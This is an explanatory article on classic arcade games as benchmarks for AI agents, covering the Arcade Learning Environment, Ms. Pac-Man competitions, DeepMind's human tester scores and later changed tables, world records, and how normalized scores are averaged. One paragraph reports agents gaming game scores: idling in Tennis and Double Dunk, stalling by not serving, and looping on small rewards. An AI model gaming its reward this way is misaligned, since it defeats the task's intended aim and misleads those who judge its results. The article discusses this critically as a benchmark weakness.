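# Classic arcade games as tests of AI agents, and what the gap to human scores shows

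## How arcade games became tests for AI agents

Since the 1990s, researchers have tested artificial intelligence on arcade games such as Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Breakout. The program that plays the game, called an agent, observes the game and chooses the control inputs. The games have built-in scoring, and people have been setting scores on them for more than forty years, so agents are easy to compare with humans. The gap is the difference between an agent's score and a stated human score on the same game under stated conditions.

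Comparisons between AI agents and human players are less direct than they seem, because in most published papers the agent plays a home-console remake of the arcade game. The research software that runs the remake can also let the agent read the console's memory or return to an earlier point in the game, which no human player could do.

### One second of Ms. Pac-Man

Ms. Pac-Man reached arcades in 1982 as the sequel to Pac-Man (1980). The player steers a character through a maze, eating pills while four ghosts chase her. The player loses a life by touching a ghost. Each maze also holds four power pills, which briefly turn the ghosts blue and let the player eat them. A pill scores 10 points, a power pill 50, and the ghosts 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 if the player catches all four in a row.

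Suppose an agent plays the version for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. An emulator, a program that imitates the old hardware on a modern computer, produces 60 screens, or frames, per second. Each frame is an *observation*, a picture 160 dots wide and 210 high. The agent responds with an *action*, a joystick position with or without the button pressed. Agents rarely act on every frame. For the first results in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), the agent chose an action on every fifth frame, or twelve times per second. After each decision, the agent receives a *reward*, normally the change in the game's score.

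Suppose an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man makes twelve decisions in a second. If she eats one pill after the third decision and another after the eighth, the agent receives two rewards of 10 and ten of zero. If she runs into a ghost on the twelfth, that reward is still zero, because losing a life takes away no points, only the chance to earn more with that life. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, noted that for this reason agents often struggle to learn the value of a life. An *episode* is one play of the game, from the start to game over or a time limit, and its score is the sum of its rewards.

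Reinforcement learning means training an agent by trial and error so that it collects more reward. In training, though, most agents do not maximise the plain sum. They maximise a discounted one:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a 10-point pill a hundred decisions away (about eight seconds) counts for only 3.7 points now. Researchers deliberately train the agent on this discounted sum but grade it on the undiscounted score. Machado and colleagues report that agents generally score better when trained this way, because discounting discourages them from putting off points.

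A single frame also does not show which way an object is moving, and it may omit an object entirely, because some Atari games draw objects only on every other frame. The slow fade of 1970s television screens hid the flicker. Researchers therefore usually merge neighbouring frames and give the agent the last few together. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used four frames in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

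### Why researchers chose these games

Arcade games are attractive as tests because they have built-in scores. Their designers decided decades ago what counts as doing well, which researchers must decide themselves when they invent a test.

Speed matters nearly as much, since an agent that learns by trial and error needs many trials. The Atari 2600 had a 1.19 MHz processor and 128 bytes of working memory, so a modern computer can imitate it much faster than it originally ran. Bellemare and colleagues measured up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the normal rate, and at that speed a five-minute game takes three seconds.

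"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" proposed Atari 2600 games mainly as a way to measure whether one method could handle many different tasks. The paper argued that a handful of test problems could not show this, because researchers end up fitting the method to the problems. It called for tasks that were varied, interesting enough to resemble situations an agent might face in practice, and made by someone other than the researchers. Companies had released over 500 games for the Atari 2600, including shooters, sports games, puzzles and action-adventures, and none of the designers had AI research in mind.

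That last condition mattered because the AI competitions of the time mostly used problems that researchers had written themselves, which often gave the agent a list of variables instead of a picture. In researchers' simplified versions of Pong, a game lasted 200 to 1,000 time steps. On the Atari, it can easily last 10,000. The Atari paddle also responds in an odd way that no researcher would have designed into a problem, since fully predicting its position requires the last 18 inputs.

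Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, give another reason to use games designed for people: we know a human can learn them, however hard they are for a machine. Human scores also give some idea of what a good result is.

The independence is only partial, however. For every game, a researcher still has to write the code that reads the score and decides when play has ended. A score can also reward behaviour that no player would consider playing the game. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, an agent that did nothing, and so never lost a point, got the best result in Bellemare and colleagues' learning tests. Tennis needed a time limit because an agent could prolong the game indefinitely by not serving. Machado and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an agent repeatedly collects small rewards in a loop and ignores what a human would take to be the aim of the game.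 They still used the score as their measure because everyone else did, but warned that a higher score is not necessarily progress in AI.

### Pac-Man, Ms. Pac-Man and the competitions

Research on the Pac-Man games is older than the Atari tests. Rohlfshagen, Liu and colleagues (2017) survey two decades of it in *Pac-Man Conquers Academia*. The earliest work they found that used evolutionary methods is by John Koza. He used genetic programming, in which a computer generates small programs, keeps the ones that score better and recombines them. His programs combined 15 ready-made functions, such as one that moved Pac-Man towards the nearest pill. Bonet and Stauffer later trained simple neural networks on a series of mazes that grew harder as the networks improved. Gallagher and Ledwich gave their networks the area around Pac-Man as input, instead of hand-picked facts about the game. Although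 they often removed all but one ghost, none of their networks cleared a maze.

Most researchers at the time built their own version of Pac-Man, often a much simpler one. Koza's version had a single maze, its own point values, and ghosts that all behaved alike. Scores from different papers could therefore hardly be compared.

The original Pac-Man has its own weakness as a test, because its ghosts follow fixed rules and the same moves always produce the same chase. Strategy guides of the early 1980s printed routes for players to memorise, and a player who follows them perfectly can reach the maximum of 3,333,360 points, after which a bug stops the game. A program could do the same by replaying a stored list of moves, without reacting to the screen.

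The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man move partly at random. In the arcade game, the randomness affects only two of the four ghosts, for the first several seconds of each level, but the rest of the chase depends on where those ghosts end up, so a memorised route is useless. Galván-López and colleagues (2010) called this unpredictability the most challenging element of the game. Simon Lucas, who wrote a version of Ms. Pac-Man for research, tested its effect by fixing the random numbers so that every game unfolded the same way. High-scoring programs became much easier to evolve, but they played well only in the fixed game.

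In 2007 the University of Essex began a series of Ms. Pac-Man competitions, which finally gave researchers a common version of the game. In the Screen-Capture Competition, which ran until 2011, entrants wrote programs that read the game off the screen as a person would and sent back joystick moves. Thawonmas and Ashida, who also entered, wrote in *Evolution Strategy for Optimizing Parameters* (2010) that the contest was hard because the ghosts behaved semi-randomly, programs had a response time of 67 milliseconds, and they had no access to the information inside the game engine. The highest score over a set of runs won. The first contest drew five entries, of which three worked, and the default program came first with 3,810 points. The 2011 winner scored 36,280.

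Much of that progress came from work on reading the screen accurately, which winners almost always had to do before strategy mattered. A second contest, Ms. Pac-Man vs Ghosts, removed that obstacle in 2011 by connecting programs directly to a new version of the game. Programs had 40 milliseconds per move, and entrants could also write programs for the ghosts. By its fourth and last round, in 2012, the contest had 84 competitors from 25 countries. A third contest, which began in 2016, limited each character's view to part of the maze and let the ghosts send one another messages. Its first round drew two entries for Ms. Pac-Man.

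Each of these programs was built for one game. Fitzgerald and Congdon's program, which won in 2008, stored the positions of all the pills in advance and distinguished between the mazes. It chose among four kinds of action (Graze, Eat, Evade and Run) using rules its authors had written, and it could not have played a different game such as Space Invaders. A good result showed that its authors understood Ms. Pac-Man and could put that understanding into code.

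### The Arcade Learning Environment

Bellemare and colleagues built the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) to test how well a single agent design can handle many different games. ALE is free software that wraps Stella, an Atari 2600 emulator, and gives dozens of games the same interface. In every game, the agent receives frames and rewards and sends back actions.

There are 18 possible actions, because the joystick has nine positions (three across by three down) and the button can be pressed or not in each. Many games use fewer. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) lists nine for Ms. Pac-Man and three for Pong.

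ALE can also give agents the console's entire 1,024-bit working memory. In Bellemare and colleagues' tests, agents that learned from memory did no better than agents that learned from the screen image, even though the memory holds the true state of the game and the screen is only a picture of it. They suggest that the layout of the screen carries structure that is hard to recover from the raw bits.

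Saving and restoring makes a much bigger difference. ALE can store the exact state of the game and return to it later, so a program can try a move, see the result, then go back and try another. It cannot try everything, because with 18 actions on each of 60 frames, one second of play has about 10⁷⁵ possible continuations. But a search that concentrates on the promising ones does very well. In Asterix, the better of two search methods averaged 290,700 points, against 987 for the best learning agent. On 49 of 55 games, at least one of the two methods beat every learning agent and simple baseline. They took about 15 seconds to compute each move, so a five-minute game of 3,600 moves took about 15 hours. Human players cannot test moves in advance like this, and scores from such a search should be treated separately from those of agents that play straight through.

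ALE lacked the randomness that made Ms. Pac-Man appealing to the competition organisers. The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and the original ALE began every game from the same state, so the same inputs always produced the same game. Machado and colleagues showed that a crude program that stored and repeated its best sequence of moves could get competitive scores in several games. Their remedy was sticky actions, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous input instead of using the new one, so a memorised sequence no longer works.

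### What "general" meant

Bellemare and colleagues followed the standard machine learning practice of not grading a system on the examples used to build it. They set aside five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) for adjusting their methods. To choose the test games, they started with the 381 Atari 2600 games listed on Wikipedia at the time. Of these, 123 had their own page and a single-player mode, ran in ALE, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. They picked 50 of the 123 at random. Ideally, researchers would run the finished method on the test games once and change nothing afterwards.

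The researchers used the first five games, which they called "training games", to decide how fast the agent should learn, how often it should try a random action, and how it should divide up the screen. They carried these design choices over to the other fifty games, but the agent still learned every game from scratch, practising for 5,000 episodes before the 500 that counted. "General" described a learning method that works on many games without a person adapting it to each, not a single trained agent that can play them all or play a new game without practice.

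That is a modest sense of the word, but the test could catch failures. DISCO, one of the five ways of representing the screen, was meant to detect and track the objects in a game. It performed reasonably well on the games used for tuning but much worse on the unseen ones. Had it been tested only on the tuning games, it would have looked like a sound general method.

The paper described the Atari as a stepping stone and proposed that, once general play on it was within reach, researchers should move on to the Commodore 64, then the Nintendo, and so on towards current consoles and eventually the real world.

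Later researchers did not keep to the original plan. Machado and colleagues found that by 2017 some were tuning their methods on the whole collection of games and some were tuning them separately for each game. Others did something in between, such as Wang and colleagues, who retuned two settings of one agent on nine games and then reported its results on the full collection, including those nine. This may have done little harm, because settings that suit nine games will not necessarily raise an agent's scores on the others. But the results are weaker evidence of generality than the original plan would have given.

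### From seven games to 57

A 2013 paper from DeepMind, an AI company in London, made the Atari tests famous. In it, Mnih and colleagues presented DQN (Deep Q-Network), a neural network that learned to play from the pixels alone. They used the same design and settings for seven ALE games, and a longer paper in 2015 covered 49. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, treats the step from raw pixels to joystick moves as a major achievement. Earlier systems had mostly relied on people to decide which screen features mattered.

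The number of games then settled at 57, almost by accident. DeepMind researchers added eight to the 49 later in 2015, and by the end of that year Wang and colleagues wrote that ALE "is composed of 57 Atari games". ALE supports more games than that, and Machado and colleagues used 60, but 57 became the convention. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, treats the 57 as the standard set, and so do Aitchison and colleagues. They counted 2,295 citations of ALE by March 2022, against 1,275 for four rival collections of games combined. They also found that running all 57 games had become too expensive for most researchers. Of 17 methods with complete results on one public website, only one came from outside Google and DeepMind.

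### The arcade machine and the port

Most of the scores that AI researchers publish for "Ms. Pac-Man" come from the 1983 Atari 2600 port, a version of the game remade for different hardware. Programmers of such ports had to fit an arcade game into a cartridge that typically held two to four kilobytes, so they couldn't keep every detail. Some ports also changed the scoring. In the Atari port of the original Pac-Man, a pill scores one point and a power pill five, a tenth of the arcade values, according to Arcade History's *Pac-Man* page. Scores from that port therefore can't be compared directly with arcade scores.

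Not all of the suite's 57 games began in arcades. Pitfall! was created for the console, so it has no arcade original to compare with.

With Ms. Pac-Man the versions multiply, because the competitions had their own.

| Version of Ms. Pac-Man | Where agents played it | What the agent receives | Points to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Windows release, or a Java version in a web page | Screen-Capture Competition, 2007–2011 | The picture on the screen | Results depend on the computer and on how well the program reads the screen |
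| A rewrite in Java | Ms. Pac-Man vs Ghosts, 2011–2012 | The state of the game, directly | No bonus fruit, shorter tunnels, mostly constant speeds, ghosts written by entrants |
| Atari 2600 port | ALE, from 2012 | The screen or the console's memory | No randomness unless researchers add it |

An agent's score can depend more on the version of the game than on how well the agent plays. Robles and Lucas ran the same program on the original game, using screen capture, and on their own rewrite of it, where it scored about three times as much. Part of the gap came from the program's direct connection to the rewrite, and part came from differences between the two versions of the game.

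Rohlfshagen and colleagues left the scores of individual papers out of their survey because they thought quoting them would mislead. Yet they remark in a footnote that DeepMind's method did poorly at Ms. Pac-Man compared with the best programs they cover. DeepMind's agent had played the Atari port, while the programs in the survey had played the Windows release, the Java rewrite and various other versions.

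## Which human the agent is compared with

Even when an agent and a person play the same version of a game, the gap between their scores depends on who the person is. A newcomer has played the game for a few minutes at most, a hired tester has practised for a couple of hours, and a record holder has the best registered score, sometimes after years of play.

For Asteroids on the Atari, most papers use a human tester's score of 47,389. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) lists a world record of 10,506,650. DeepMind's Agent57 (*Agent57*, 2020) averaged 150,855, which is more than three times the tester's score and about 1.4% of the record.

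### What "human-level" and "superhuman" mean

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) defined "human-level" as a score of at least 75% on a scale for each game where random play is 0% and the human tester's score is 100%. Its agent, DQN, reached that level on 29 of 49 games but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

An agent reaches the 75% line when its score covers three quarters of the distance from random play to the tester's score. In Pong, where the score is points won minus points lost, random play gets −20.7 and the tester got 9.3, according to the 2015 scores reprinted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015). The line is therefore at 1.8, so an agent that wins by two points counts as human-level even though the tester won by about nine. In Double Dunk, a basketball game,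 random play lost by 18.6 points on average and the tester lost by 15.5, so an agent can match the tester and still lose badly.

"Superhuman" has no agreed threshold. Some researchers use it for any agent that beats the human tester, and Fan notes that Agent57's developers used it after their agent beat the tester on all 57 games. Toromanoff and colleagues reserve the word for agents that beat the world record. They grade lower scores as a percentage of the distance from random play to the record: under 1% is "failing", under 10% "poor", under 50% "medium" and under 100% "fair". Agent57's score in Asteroids would be "poor" on this scale.

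Fan also wants agents to beat the records, but adds that a superhuman agent should learn as efficiently as people do. He proposes limiting training to 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play. Under this definition, an agent could play better than anyone alive and still not count as superhuman because it had trained for too long.

Papers also describe the tester in different ways. Mnih and colleagues wrote of a "professional human games tester" and, in their methods, of an "expert". *Agent57* lists the tester's scores under "Average Human", and Fan also calls the tester's score a human average. Toromanoff and colleagues call it the "beginner" baseline. "Average" is probably the most misleading of these terms. DeepMind averaged a tester's scores over several plays, not the scores of a sample of people, so an agent that passes 100% has not been shown to play better than the average person.

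### How DeepMind made the tester scores

The human tester DeepMind compared with DQN played on the same emulator as the agents, at the normal 60 frames per second. DeepMind turned the sound off, because the agents had none, and did not let the tester pause, save or reload. After about two hours of practice on each game, the tester played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The human score was the average over those episodes, and DQN's score was the average over 30 episodes with the same time limit.

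Mnih and colleagues also used human speed to set the random end of the scale. Their random program chose a new action ten times per second, which they considered about the fastest a person can press the fire button. When they tried 60 times per second, DQN's relative score changed by more than 5% in only six games, and DQN was far ahead of the tester in all six.

These conditions allow a fair contest over five minutes of play, but the tester is not a good measure of what people can do. The tester had only two hours of practice on each game, while DQN had the equivalent of 38 days. The time limit also hides some of the difference between an adequate player and an excellent one, since someone who could survive for an hour gets no credit for the other 55 minutes.

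The paper refers to the tester in the singular throughout. If one person did play all 49 games, the scores also reflect that person's strengths and weaknesses. In Private Eye, a detective game, the tester scored 69,571, over two thirds of the record of 101,800 that Toromanoff and colleagues list. In Video Pinball, the tester scored 17,298, barely more than the 16,257 from random play, while the record is over 89 million. An agent score of 100%, which means matching the tester, therefore represents quite different levels of skill in these two games.

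### The reference table changed

Most papers since 2015 have not used all the human scores from this procedure. Van Hasselt and colleagues state that their human scores are the ones Mnih and colleagues used, and give 15,693.4 for Ms. Pac-Man. Wang and colleagues published a table a few months later that gives 6,951.6 for the same game.

Ms. Pac-Man is one of 33 games whose human score differs between the two tables, out of the 49 games that appear in both. This count leaves out a rounding difference in Kung-Fu Master. The human score went up in 23 of the 33 and down in ten. The scores for random play stayed the same.

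The main text of Wang and colleagues' paper does not explain where the new human scores came from. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), which takes its human scores from that paper, describes its table as covering 30 minutes of simulated play. If the tester had 30 minutes instead of five, that could explain many of the increases, such as the rise in Seaquest from 20,182 to 42,055.

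More time cannot explain the lower human score in Ms. Pac-Man, though, because players never lose points in that game. A misprint is also unlikely. Van Hasselt and colleagues list a human score of 15,375 for Ms. Pac-Man in a separate table for games that begin partway through an expert's play. Perhaps DeepMind collected new plays for some of the games, possibly from a different person. The 16 unchanged scores suggest that it did not replace the whole column.

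An agent's standing can change a lot depending on which table of human scores is used. The last two columns below use the same 2015 DQN scores and differ only in the human score.

| Game | Human score, 2015 table | Human score, later table | DQN by the 2015 table | DQN by the later table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15,693.4 | 6,951.6 | 13% | 30% |
| Beam Rider | 5,774.7 | 16,926.5 | 120% | 39% |
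| Enduro | 309.6 | 860.5 | 97% | 35% |
| Seaquest | 20,181.8 | 42,054.7 | 26% | 12% |
| Chopper Command | 9,881.8 | 7,387.8 | 65% | 89% |
| Fishing Derby | 5.5 | −38.7 | 94% | 172% |

In Beam Rider, DQN goes from beating the human to less than half of the human level, without playing any differently. The overall count hardly moves. By the later table, DQN's 2015 scores reach the 75% line on 26 games instead of 29. Beam Rider, Enduro, H.E.R.O. and Up and Down drop out, and Chopper Command comes in. So the choice of table matters much more for a claim about one game than for a claim about the whole set. (If the later human scores do come from longer games, the last column is also unfair to DQN, which had only five minutes.)

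Some later papers credit the new numbers correctly, including *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* and *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which names the exact table in Wang and colleagues' paper. Others wrongly credit the 2015 paper. In 2019, Toromanoff and colleagues listed 6,951.6 for Ms. Pac-Man in a column attributed to Mnih and colleagues. Lu, Xia and colleagues repeated the mistake in July 2026 in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. They printed the later scores for 26 games and described them as the professional human scores reported by Mnih and colleagues.

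Lu and colleagues mention that DQN Zoo, DeepMind's public collection of agent code, distributes the same values. Many researchers probably get them there. The human scores in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), for example, come from DQN Zoo. Anyone who copies the numbers from there and needs a paper to cite will naturally think of the one that introduced the tester. *ANO* (2026) states that the reference scores "follow Mnih et al. (2015)", which could by now mean either table.

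Because the numbers differ, the wrong citation misleads readers about the procedure behind the human scores. Someone who follows the reference finds two hours of practice, 20 episodes and a five-minute limit, and will assume that a person scored 6,951.6 at Ms. Pac-Man under those conditions.

The tester table does not cover games outside the usual 57. For three of these, *ANO* uses human scores from a 2020 paper by Vieillard and colleagues: 3,000 for Elevator Action, 4,000 for Carnival and 3,000 for Air Raid. These round figures do not look like averages of actual play.

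### Where the records come from

The record scores come from Twin Galaxies, a scorekeeping organisation that began in an Iowa arcade in the early 1980s and now runs a website. A player submits a score with evidence, now usually a video of the whole game, and other members examine it and vote on whether to accept it. The site lists each platform separately, so arcade scores are not ranked against scores from the Atari port.

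Human records are kept separately for different game settings. The Atari 2600 had difficulty switches and a switch for choosing among the variations of a game on the cartridge, and some of these settings are much easier than others. Toromanoff and colleagues list a single record per game and do not name the variation.

In Freeway, the player earns a point each time a chicken crosses the road. The listed human record is 38. In the score table of *Agent57*, a modified version of the earlier agent R2D2 averages exactly 34, with no variation between runs, which looks like a ceiling. Either the record holder found crossings that the agent could not, or the two played with different settings.

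Toromanoff and colleagues visited the site on 25 July 2019 and found records for 58 of the 61 games they tested, all except Double Dunk, Elevator Action and Tennis. They had to estimate the scores for Boxing, Enduro, Pong and Skiing because the site sometimes lists another measure, such as the distance driven in Enduro. Fan later extended the list to all 57 standard games.

The median record is about 4,400% on the scale where the tester scores 100%. One reason the records are so much higher is that record games can last for several hours. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that players could not have reached such scores in 30 minutes.

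In some games, the human record is the highest possible score. The record is 300 in Bowling, a perfect game, and 21 in Pong, a win without conceding a point. In seven others, including Seaquest and River Raid, the record is either 999,999 or 1,000,000, presumably because the counter runs out of digits. No agent can be superhuman at these games if that means beating the record.

Other records seem less demanding. The human record for Star Gunner is 77,400, and an agent that Wang and colleagues trained in 2015 averaged 89,238. Star Gunner has probably attracted fewer serious players than Asteroids, so its record may be further below what people could score.

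Some human records have turned out to be unreliable. For decades Todd Rogers held the record for Dragster, an Atari 2600 racing game, with a time of 5.51 seconds. An analysis of the game's code indicated that the time was impossible, and in January 2018 Twin Galaxies removed all his scores. That April it also removed the scores of Billy Mitchell, a well-known Pac-Man and Donkey Kong player, after concluding that recordings of two of his Donkey Kong records did not come from an unmodified arcade machine. Mitchell denied cheating and sued. They settled in January 2024, and Twin Galaxies restored his scores in a historical archive.

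Neither case is likely to have affected the AI comparisons. Toromanoff and colleagues collected their records more than a year after both scores were removed, and neither Dragster nor Donkey Kong is on their list. The list could still include a false record that nobody had challenged by then.

### The case for each reference

In 2012, Bellemare and colleagues considered adding the scores of a beginner and an expert to their scale, but remarked that human scores raise issues of their own. They instead used a set of very simple programs, such as one that always presses the same button. This avoids having to choose which human to compare agents with, but the results are hard to interpret, since few readers know how well such a program plays Asteroids.

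For questions about learning, the natural comparison is with a newcomer, a person who has never seen the game. An untrained agent is also new to the game, but it lacks the newcomer's general knowledge. Toromanoff and colleagues note that people already expect climbing a ladder to be useful and touching a skull to be harmful, while an agent has to learn this. Newcomers also improve quickly, so their scores depend heavily on whether researchers measure them after two minutes or twenty. No table of newcomers' scores has come into general use.

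The advantage of using the tester is that DeepMind controlled the conditions. The tester and the agents used the same emulator and time limit, and both scores are averages. The table also covers all 57 games, which lets researchers compare new agents with ten years of older ones. But as Fan and Toromanoff and colleagues argue, a tester with two hours of practice understates what people can do, and calling an agent superhuman for beating one is misleading. They object more to the word "superhuman" than to the measurement. "Better than a tester with two hours of practice" would accurately describe many agents, if the numbers did come from the 2015 procedure.

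Toromanoff and colleagues argue for comparing agents with human records by pointing to how researchers judge AI in other games. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, rather than a beginner. For "superhuman" to mean the same thing on Atari, agents should be compared with players who are just as strong. Records also leave agents room to improve in most games long after they have outscored the tester.

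A human record is hard to compare fairly with an agent's score, because the record is one person's best game, which may be chosen from a thousand, while the agent's score is an average. AlphaGo's match was a fairer comparison because both players had to perform on the day and either could have a bad game.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a player's scores follow an exponential distribution, in which low scores are common and high ones increasingly rare. The expected best of n games is then the player's average multiplied by

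1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For 1,000 games, this makes the best score about 7.5 times the average. If a hundred equally good players each play 1,000 games, their record is about 12 times the average. In a game where random play scores close to zero, an agent that plays exactly as well as those hundred people would average about 8% of that record, and Toromanoff and colleagues would grade it "poor".

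Real scores will not follow this pattern exactly, and in games with a low maximum score, such as Pong, the effect nearly disappears. Luck also does not explain the whole gap. The median record is 44 times the tester's level, more than the calculation would produce even with a hundred players, and longer games and greater skill must account for much of the rest. Still, an agent that scores below a record may well be better than the person who set it. To find out, researchers would need that person's average over many games, played with the same settings and time limit as the agent.

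## How the gap is calculated and averaged

Points are worth different amounts in different games. An agent that outscores the tester by six points at Pong has played almost perfectly, while a single pill in Ms. Pac-Man is worth more than six points. Researchers therefore convert scores to percentages before comparing games or averaging across them.

### From points to percentages

The scale on which random play is 0% and the tester's score is 100% comes from this formula:

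human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

"Agent" and "random" are average scores in a game, and "human" is the reference score, normally the tester's. An agent that scores lower than random play gets a negative percentage.

Subtracting the random score matters most in games where random play earns many points. In Atlantis, random play scores 12,850 and the tester 29,028, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper that introduced DeepMind's agent MuZero. An agent that scores 14,000 has almost half the tester's points but a normalized score of only 7%.

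The percentage can also depend heavily on who measured random play. Toromanoff and colleagues use the same tester score for Atlantis as the MuZero paper but list 22,188 for random play. An agent that scores a million points gets 14,295% with their random-play figure and 6,102% with the MuZero paper's.

When Bellemare and colleagues proposed normalizing scores in 2012, they ideally wanted the same percentage in different games to mean equally good play. The formula above does not achieve this, as two simple games show.

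### Pong and Breakout

In Pong, random play scores −20.7, and the tester scored 14.6 in the table that most papers use. The first side to reach 21 wins, so the best possible result is 21 to nil. Perfect play gets

(21 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 41.7 / 35.3 = 118%

In Breakout, the player uses a bouncing ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Random play scores 1.7 and the tester scored 30.5. Clearing both of the game's walls gives the maximum of 864, which is also the human record. Perfect play gets

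(864 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 862.3 / 28.8 = 2,994%

An agent that never concedes a point at Pong scores 118%, but an agent with the same percentage in Breakout has about 36 points, or 4% of the maximum. By the same calculation, a perfect result is 108% in Skiing, 201% in Bowling and 832% in Boxing.

An agent's percentage depends largely on how well the human tester played. In Double Dunk, the tester finished only 2.2 points above random play, so each point an agent gains adds 45 percentage points to its result, compared with 2.8 in Pong. An agent that wins at Double Dunk by 24 points gets 1,936% in Fan's table of results.

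Scores also rise unevenly with skill, even within one game. If an agent wins a fixed 50% of its rallies at Pong, it ties on average and gets 59% on the normalized scale. If it wins 60% of rallies, it wins by about seven points on average and gets 78%. At 90% of rallies, it wins by about 19 points and gets 112%. Improving from 50% to 60% of rallies therefore adds about 20 percentage points to the normalized score, compared with six or seven for improving from 90% to 100%.

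In games that continue until the player dies, the effect is reversed. If a game consists of equally hard waves, a player who dies in one wave out of ten clears nine waves per life on average, and a player who dies in one out of a hundred clears 99. If the first player is the tester and random play scores nothing, the second gets 1,100%. Percentages in the thousands may therefore reflect a small reduction in the rate of mistakes, which is an improvement but doesn't make the agent "eleven times better" in any ordinary sense.

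### Putting the record in place of the tester

Toromanoff and colleagues and Fan keep the formula but replace the tester's score with the human record:

record-normalized score = (agent − random) / (record − random)

A perfect game now scores 100% in both Pong and Breakout, because the record in each is the maximum possible score. The tester scores 85% in Pong and 3% in Breakout.

The same results can look strong or weak depending on the scale. Rainbow, a 2017 agent, combined six improvements to DQN. When Toromanoff and colleagues measure its published scores against the tester's, the median is about 200%, but against the records it is 4.2%.

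Two agents rank in the same order within a game on either scale, because the formula divides both scores by the same number. But the choice of scale changes how much each game counts in an average. A point counts for more in games where the reference player did badly.

The record scale still produces some huge percentages. In Assault, MuZero averaged 143,972 points against a listed record of 8,647, or about 1,700%. Agents can play a few games forever, so Toromanoff and colleagues had to cap those scores at 200% of the record to calculate an average. Their agent, Rainbow-IQN, reached the cap in three of 58 games. Those three games account for a third of its mean of 30.9%, so a different cap would have changed the mean considerably.

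### Averages that disagree

Even after normalizing, researchers have a percentage for every game and usually want one number for the whole set. The choice of average can decide which agent comes out ahead. Here are invented results for two agents on five games:

| Game | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 90% |
| 2 | 10% | 120% |
| 3 | 160% | 150% |
| 4 | 170% | 300% |
| 5 | 3,000% | 400% |

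Suppose the researchers trained each agent four times on each game and got the same result every time. That gives 20 scores per agent, which they can combine in several ways:

| Measure | How it works | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the games up and divide by five | 668% | 212% | A |
| Median | Take the middle game | 160% | 150% | A |
| Capped mean | Count anything above 100% as 100%, then take the mean | 62% | 98% | B |
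| Interquartile mean | Drop the lowest and highest quarter of the 20 scores and average the rest | 118% | 186% | B |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | Average the shortfall below 100% | 38% | 2% | B |

Agent A leads on the mean only because of game 5. If the tester's margin over random play in that game had been ten times as large, A's result there would be 300% and B's 40%. B would then lead with a mean of 140% to A's 128%, even though neither agent had played differently.

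Bellemare and colleagues ran into this problem in their first set of results. Their simple programs scored at most two points in Zaxxon, while a learning method called LSH averaged 3,365. When scores were normalized by the simple programs' scores, that one game made LSH look far better overall than the other methods. The mean can also be high despite failures in some games. MuZero's 27,665% in Assault adds 485 percentage points to a mean over 57 games. If MuZero improved from random play to the tester's level in a game where it fails, the mean would rise by less than two points.

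The median depends only on the middle of the ranked scores, so such outliers don't distort it, but an agent can also score zero on nearly half the games without lowering it. Fan adds that researchers could raise the median by tuning their agent for the few games near the middle. He recommends reporting both the mean and the median, which can differ widely. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (Fan and Xiao, 2022) reports a mean of 9,620% and a median of 1,146% for the same agent, which passed 22 human records.

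Capping removes the benefit of enormous scores in easy games, so the capped mean is useful for judging whether an agent can reach the tester's level in every game. Its weakness is that two agents that both do so get the same result. It also depends completely on the tester's scores, including in games such as Double Dunk where the tester played poorly. The optimality gap gives nearly the same information, and equals 100% minus the capped mean if no score falls below random play.

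The best-known real case in which the mean, median and capped mean disagree about which agent is better is the comparison of MuZero with Agent57. According to the paper *Agent57*, MuZero had the higher mean (5,662% against 4,766%) and the higher median (2,382% against 1,933%). But Agent57 had the higher capped mean (100% against 89.9%) because it beat the tester in all 57 games, while MuZero beat the tester in only 51. In Venture, MuZero did no better than random play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives slightly different figures for MuZero but ranks the two agents in the same order on the median and the capped mean.

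MuZero scored higher in most of the games it could play, but Agent57 could play more games, so neither agent is better overall. Agent57's result is probably more relevant to a claim about generality.

A graph can show more than any average. Bellemare and colleagues suggested plotting, for every percentage, the share of games in which an agent scores at least that much. If one agent's curve is above another's everywhere, every reasonable average will favour the first agent. When the curves cross, as they often do in practice, choosing an average means deciding which part of the graph matters most.

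### How much is luck

All these calculations treat an agent's score as fixed, but training the same agent again gives a different score. The network starts from random values, the agent tries random actions while it learns, and even the timing of operations on a graphics processor can change the outcome. Researchers call each complete training from scratch a *run*.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that papers typically used three to ten runs per game, and that five or fewer had been common since DQN. Researchers used so few runs because five runs on 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Most papers published an average without indicating how much it might change if someone repeated the experiment.

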